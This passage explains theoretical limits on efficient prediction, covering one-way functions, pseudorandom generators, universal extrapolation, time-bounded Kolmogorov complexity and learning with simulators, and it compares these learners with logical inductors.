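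The developer could add a penalty for inconsistent answers. Accuracy and consistency tend to go together. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested on questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. But neither property ensures the other. A program that answers 50% to every question passes the test on opposites perfectly, though its answers carry no information. The model o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed that test more than half the time. Nobody had trained it to pass, so a search that targeted consistency might do better.

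The search would still need a separate rule for every kind of inconsistency. A trader can contribute one such rule without predicting anything, as the trader that buys and sells A and not-A does. But a program in the developer's search has to answer every question, so it may contain a useful correction and still score badly because its other answers are poor.

The developer could instead attach the corrections to the best program found so far, but corrections can interfere with one another. Suppose the program prices A at 50 cents, B at 45 and not-B at 55, and somebody proves that A implies B. One correction raises B to 50 cents, so that B is at least as probable as A. B and not-B now sum to $1.05, so another correction scales them down to 47.6 and 52.4 cents. B is again cheaper than A, and the first correction has to be applied again. Prices that no correction would change are a fixed point,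 so the developer would have to search for one, as MarketMaker does.

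## Predicting efficiently generated data with an efficient learner

A developer who wants a fast program that predicts well also needs a fast way to find it. Suppose an efficient process generates the data, and some efficient program predicts them well. If one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, no single polynomial-time learner can do almost as well as that program in every such case after a reasonable amount of data. This aim is already more modest than logical induction, because the learner doesn't have to set prices or value open bets.

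### Predicting bits from a secret seed

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers recovers the primes from their product in polynomial time. Formally, every polynomial-time program, given the function's output on a random input, has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output.

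A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) recall in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

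Suppose a generator turns a 100-bit seed into a million bits. A short, fast program containing the generator and the seed predicts every bit correctly. Now suppose a learner that doesn't know the seed sees the bits one at a time and, after the first thousand, predicts 60% of the rest correctly. We could then test whether a million-bit string came from the generator by running the learner on it and checking whether it gets more than 55% right. On truly random bits it would get about 50% right, and its chance of reaching 55% would be negligible. The learner would therefore break the generator, even if it never worked out the seed.

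After 200 bits, almost certainly only one of the 2^100 seeds still fits, so the learner has enough information to predict the rest. Solomonoff induction would soon predict almost perfectly, since its total log loss is at most about 100 bits plus the length of the generator's program. But finding the seed is hard. Trying all of them at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years.

The definition of a pseudorandom generator concerns what happens as the seed grows, so strictly it doesn't cover 100-bit seeds, because 2^100 is a constant. For an s-bit seed, the learner's time and data may grow only polynomially in s. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) restates the known result that one-way functions rule out an efficient universal learner, even one that gets polynomially many observations and is allowed a constant error. The paper proves a similar result for quantum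 data, assuming that a quantum computer can efficiently generate puzzles with solutions that no efficient quantum algorithm can find.

### What a guarantee in the limit allows

This seems to contradict the guarantee for a clocked mixture of all polynomial-time predictors, which runs in slightly more than polynomial time and competes with each of them. The program that contains the seed is one of these predictors, so the mixture must eventually predict the generator's bits.

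A program can take a very long time to join the mixture. If the list orders programs by length, one with a 100-bit seed may not join until about bit 2^100, and until then the mixture may give every bit a probability of 50%. The mixture's extra loss is at most about 2^100 bits, which is a constant for any fixed seed, so the average loss per bit still approaches zero. But this guarantee isn't useful for a million-bit sequence, which ends long before bit 2^100.

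| Seed length | Bits that almost certainly identify the seed | Bits before its program joins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | About a million |
| 40 | 80 | About a trillion |
| 100 | 200 | About 10^30 |

The growth in the last column is consistent with a guarantee in the limit, because every entry is finite, but it would violate a guarantee after polynomially many observations.

The logical induction criterion is also a guarantee in the limit. If a market prices sentences about the generator's bits, a trader that contains the seed can profit from prices near 50 cents, and a logical inductor must eventually stop those profits. But the criterion sets no deadline, so the market can try all the seeds first, however slowly. This argument therefore doesn't establish a lower bound on a logical inductor's running time from one-way functions.

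### Universal extrapolation

If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can do much more. Suppose a known program uses random bits to generate data, and we see the first part of its output. We could look for random bits that would have made the program print what we saw, then keep running the program on those bits and use what it prints next as our prediction.

To predict with the correct probabilities, the method should choose evenly among the random bits that could have produced the data so far. Suppose a program tosses two coins and prints 00 for heads-heads or heads-tails, 01 for tails-heads and 11 for tails-tails. If the first digit is 0, three outcomes of the tosses remain possible and two of them give 00, so the second digit is 0 with probability 2/3. A method that chose evenly among the three would predict 0 with that probability, while one that always chose heads-heads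 would predict 0 every time.

Universal extrapolation is the ability to make this nearly even choice in polynomial time for every efficient program. It is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist, a result that Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026), credit to Impagliazzo and Levin's *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990). Extrapolation inverts any efficient function, since it finds an input that produces a given output. The converse needs more than an ordinary inverter, which might always return the same input. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if efficient programs can find some input that produces a given output, for every efficient function, they can also find a nearly random one.

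The equivalence holds on average. The observed output must come from the program itself, and extrapolation may fail on a small fraction of outputs. The choice only has to be nearly even, within an error that shrinks polynomially.

A one-way function must resist inversion at every large enough input length. If no such function exists, each function may still be hard to invert at some lengths, so extrapolation is guaranteed only at infinitely many lengths. Chakraborty and colleagues state the equivalence in this form, for algorithms that may use a different program at each length. A predictor that works at every large enough length requires the stronger assumption that no function is one-way even at just infinitely many lengths.

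### When the process is unknown

So far the predictor has known the program that generates the data. To predict without knowing it, we can feed t random bits to a universal machine as a program and run the machine for t steps. The probabilities of its possible outputs form a time-bounded universal distribution, which works like Solomonoff's mixture with a time limit. The machine runs a given s-bit program with probability about 2^(−s), so the distribution gives every string at least about 2^(−s) times the probability that this program gives it.

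Picking and running a random program is an efficient process, so universal extrapolation applies to it and gives a predictor that doesn't need to know which program generated the data. However, extrapolation may fail on some outputs, and those could be exactly the outputs of the program we care about. A 20-bit program accounts for about a millionth of all runs, so if extrapolation fails on at most one run in 100 million, it fails on at most about 1% of that program's runs. The same guarantee for a 1,000-bit program would require a failure rate of about 10^(−303), which would take far too long to achieve.

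Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that universal prediction is possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist, but they gave neither an exact statement nor a proof. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied both. In their version, a program of constant size randomly writes a second program, which generates the data. This covers the secret seed, since the first program can pick a seed at random and write it into the second. An efficient learner can predict most sequences generated this way if and only if one-way functions don't exist. Even if they don't exist, the learner may fail on unusual second programs.

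The "Pessiland" in the paper's title is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Researchers had considered it the worst of all worlds, with neither fast algorithms nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima call it "a wonderland for machine learning".

### From measuring compression to predicting

Learning every efficient process, not just typical ones, requires a stronger assumption about compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. If x is the million-bit output of a generator with a 100-bit seed, K^t(x) is at most about 100 bits plus the length of the generator, if t is large enough. For a million random bits, it is almost always close to a million. A fast way to compute K^t would therefore break every pseudorandom generator.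 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass's *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when, for some polynomial time limit t, every efficient program fails to compute K^t on a noticeable fraction of random strings.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, proved that an efficient way to estimate K^t would make possible an efficient form of Solomonoff's method that works for every efficiently generated sequence. They assume a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that, for every string x of length ℓ and every t, very probably gives an estimate between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log ℓ), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x with no time limit.

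In their theorem, an unknown s-bit randomized program prints m symbols of n bits each within t steps. Before each symbol, the learner generates a prediction at random. A prediction counts as accurate if no event's probability under the learner's distribution differs by more than ε from its true probability, given the symbols so far. The learner must be accurate in a randomly chosen round with probability at least 1 − δ. If the assumption holds, it can do this in time polynomial in t, provided that m is at least about

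s × n² / (ε⁶ δ⁵),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldberg and colleagues restate this theorem in their survey of October 2026, and list as an open problem whether s/(ε²δ) symbols would be enough.

The next table shows the number of symbols for a 100-bit program that prints single bits, with ε and δ both set to 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Symbols, in general | Symbols in the example |
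|---|---|---|
| Time polynomial in t | s n² / (ε⁶ δ⁵) | 10^13 |
| Time t^O(1/δ), with m known in advance | s / (ε² δ) | 100,000 |
| Minimum for any learner, however slow | s/ε² + s/δ | 11,000 |

Even 10^13 symbols are far fewer than 2^100, and the number grows only in proportion to s. But the assumption is very strong, because it would make every one-way function invertible. If cryptography is secure, the assumption is false. The theorem shows that recognizing compressible data would be enough to predict them, even though the estimate is only a number and doesn't include the short program.

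### Reading the past instead of reproducing it

Hirahara and Nanashima's earlier method extrapolates from all the data seen so far. Its running time grows exponentially with the data's computational depth, which is roughly how much shorter the data's best description becomes without a time limit. Suppose the program that generates the data contains 1,000 bits that look random to every fast program, but that a short program could compute given enough time. The depth may then be about 1,000, and extrapolation may take 2^1,000 steps.

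Their new method divides the data into blocks. To predict the next symbol, the learner considers random programs that can read all the earlier blocks and have to reproduce only the part of the current block seen so far. Hirahara and Nanashima measure each block's depth with the earlier blocks as input. Using the assumption about K^t, they prove that these depths add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus O(log t) for each block. If a sequence of depth 1,000 is divided into 100 blocks, the average depth is at most ten bits a block, apart from the log t term. The exponential factor for a typical block then falls from about 2^1,000 to about 2^10, times a polynomial in t.

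The blocks can't be too short, because a program that reads the past has to work out again in every block how to use it, which takes about log t bits. This overhead could completely spoil the prediction of a one-symbol block, but it is small per symbol in a long block.

Hirahara and Nanashima use the same idea to build a learner that requires no unproved assumption. It draws random programs that read the earlier blocks until one reproduces the current block so far. If that part is ten bits long, this takes a constant times about a thousand draws. The learner comes in many versions, with different accuracies and polynomial time limits. If some polynomial-time algorithm can predict a family of bit sequences to within every constant error, then for each error a version of this learner can predict them to within that error, once the sequences are long enough.

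This seems to answer the original question, but only in the limit. If every sequence uses the same 100-bit seed, a program containing that seed predicts them all, so the learner must eventually predict them too, though this may take more than 2^100 bits. If each sequence uses a fresh seed that grows with its length, no efficient algorithm can predict the bits, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will. Hirahara and Nanashima say a large hidden constant may make the learner too slow to use. They contrast it with large language models, which predict well in practice but may not be optimal in this sense.

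The success of machine learning is consistent with these limits. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the hardness results concern learners that must handle arbitrary polynomial-size circuits, and that nobody has shown that practical methods can do this.

### Predicting labels instead of the data

In another approach, the data may be unpredictable, and the learner predicts something simpler about them. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with T rounds. An unknown efficient process generates T data points, which may depend on one another in any way. In each round the learner sees one point, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label. A function f*, fixed before the process starts, determines all the labels. The learner knows a class of functions that contains f*.

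The result depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the points are numbers and each function labels every number above some cutoff 1 and the rest 0. These functions can give a single number either label, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so d is 1.

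The learner samples from the time-bounded universal distribution instead of computing probabilities. Solomonoff's method requires the probability of the data so far, and even with a time limit, computing that probability efficiently is roughly equivalent to breaking one-way functions. Sampling is easy because it only requires picking a random program and running it for a limited time. Voitovych and colleagues use such samples as a simulator of the unknown process.

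Before the game starts, the learner collects about T simulated points by running random programs and taking one point from each output. It then lists every way that functions in the class can label these points. There are at most about T^d of these labelings, instead of 2^T, because the VC dimension is d. For example, cutoffs can label a thousand different numbers in only 1,001 ways. For each labeling, the learner trains a classifier on the simulated points. In each round of the game, it picks one of these classifiers at random according to their weights, and it lowers a classifier's weight whenever that classifier makes a mistake.

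One classifier has trained on the correct labels, although the learner doesn't know which one. On simulated data it would make only about d mistakes in T rounds. Real data may look very different from typical simulated data, but if K is the length of the shortest program that generates the real data within the time limit, the simulator gives every possible sequence at least about 1/(K² 2^K) of its real probability. The classifier's expected number of mistakes on real data is therefore at most about K² 2^K times as large. Finding it among the other classifiers adds about d log T mistakes. Up to constant factors, the expected total is at most

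d log T + d × K² × 2^K.

With K = 20 and d = 1, the second term is about 420 million. That is 0.04% of a trillion rounds, but it makes the bound useless for a million rounds. With K = 100, the term is about 10^34.

The learner's running time is polynomial in T^d and in the process's time limit, with no factor of 2^K. Voitovych and colleagues compare their method with Levin search, but when the right program is unknown, Levin search takes longer, while this learner makes more mistakes. The researchers also describe a version that takes time exponential in T but makes only about d log T + dK mistakes.

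An example with cutoffs shows why an efficient learner can't be guaranteed to make so few mistakes. Suppose the unknown cutoff lies between 0 and 1, and the process always picks the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could still be. Each label then reveals the next binary digit of the cutoff. If a pseudorandom generator produces these digits from a short seed, a program containing the seed can generate the data points. A polynomial-time learner whose mistakes grew only polynomially with K and log T would eventually predict most of the digits correctly, and so break the generator.

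### The computing assumptions

The running time in *Learning with Simulators* excludes the work done by an oracle, a procedure the learner can call that takes labeled examples and returns a function in the class that fits them. This work is trivial for cutoffs, because any number between the highest example labeled 0 and the lowest example labeled 1 will do, but it may be very hard for other classes. For instance, if the class consists of the outputs of a pseudorandom generator with different seeds, finding a function that fits means finding the seed.

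The exponent d also matters, since with a thousand rounds, T^d is a billion if d is 3 and 10^30 if d is 10. Voitovych and colleagues prove that no learner that can only draw whole simulated sequences can avoid exponential growth in d on every class, even with an oracle that finds the best-fitting function when none fits perfectly.

A stronger simulator would remove this problem. If the learner could give the simulator the data so far and get back a random continuation, the learner could run in time polynomial in both T and d, not counting the oracle's work. It could also handle labels that no function in the class fits perfectly. Such a simulator is easy to build for some processes, including systems that evolve by linear equations with random noise. But producing a random continuation for the time-bounded universal distribution is universal extrapolation, which is infeasible if one-way functions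 exist.

Without continuations, the assumption that the class contains f* is essential. Voitovych and colleagues show that if the class doesn't contain f*, a learner with any finite number of simulated sequences may make more mistakes than the best cutoff, by a number that grows in proportion to T.

### Data that react to the predictions

These learners all get at least as much time as the process that generates their data. Logical inductors are most interesting when they have less time than that, for example when they assign probabilities to the possible outputs of a 2ⁿ-step computation that no one has run yet. If generating the nth fact takes 2ⁿ steps, a learner whose running time is polynomial in 2ⁿ has time to run the computation itself, so the theorems don't provide a fast way to predict slow computations.

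The extra time also protects the learners from Putnam's argument, in which a process runs the learner and then prints whichever bit the learner gives the lower probability. In Hirahara and Nanashima's setting, the process must finish within t steps, but the learner's time limit is a larger polynomial in t, so the learner can take too long to simulate. Voitovych and colleagues instead stop the process from reacting to the learner by fixing f* before the process generates any data.

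A logical inductor is also too slow for its traders to simulate, but it still has to price sentences such as "this sentence's price on day n is below 50 cents", whose truth depends on the price it posts. None of these learners has this problem, because its predictions don't affect the process that generates its data.
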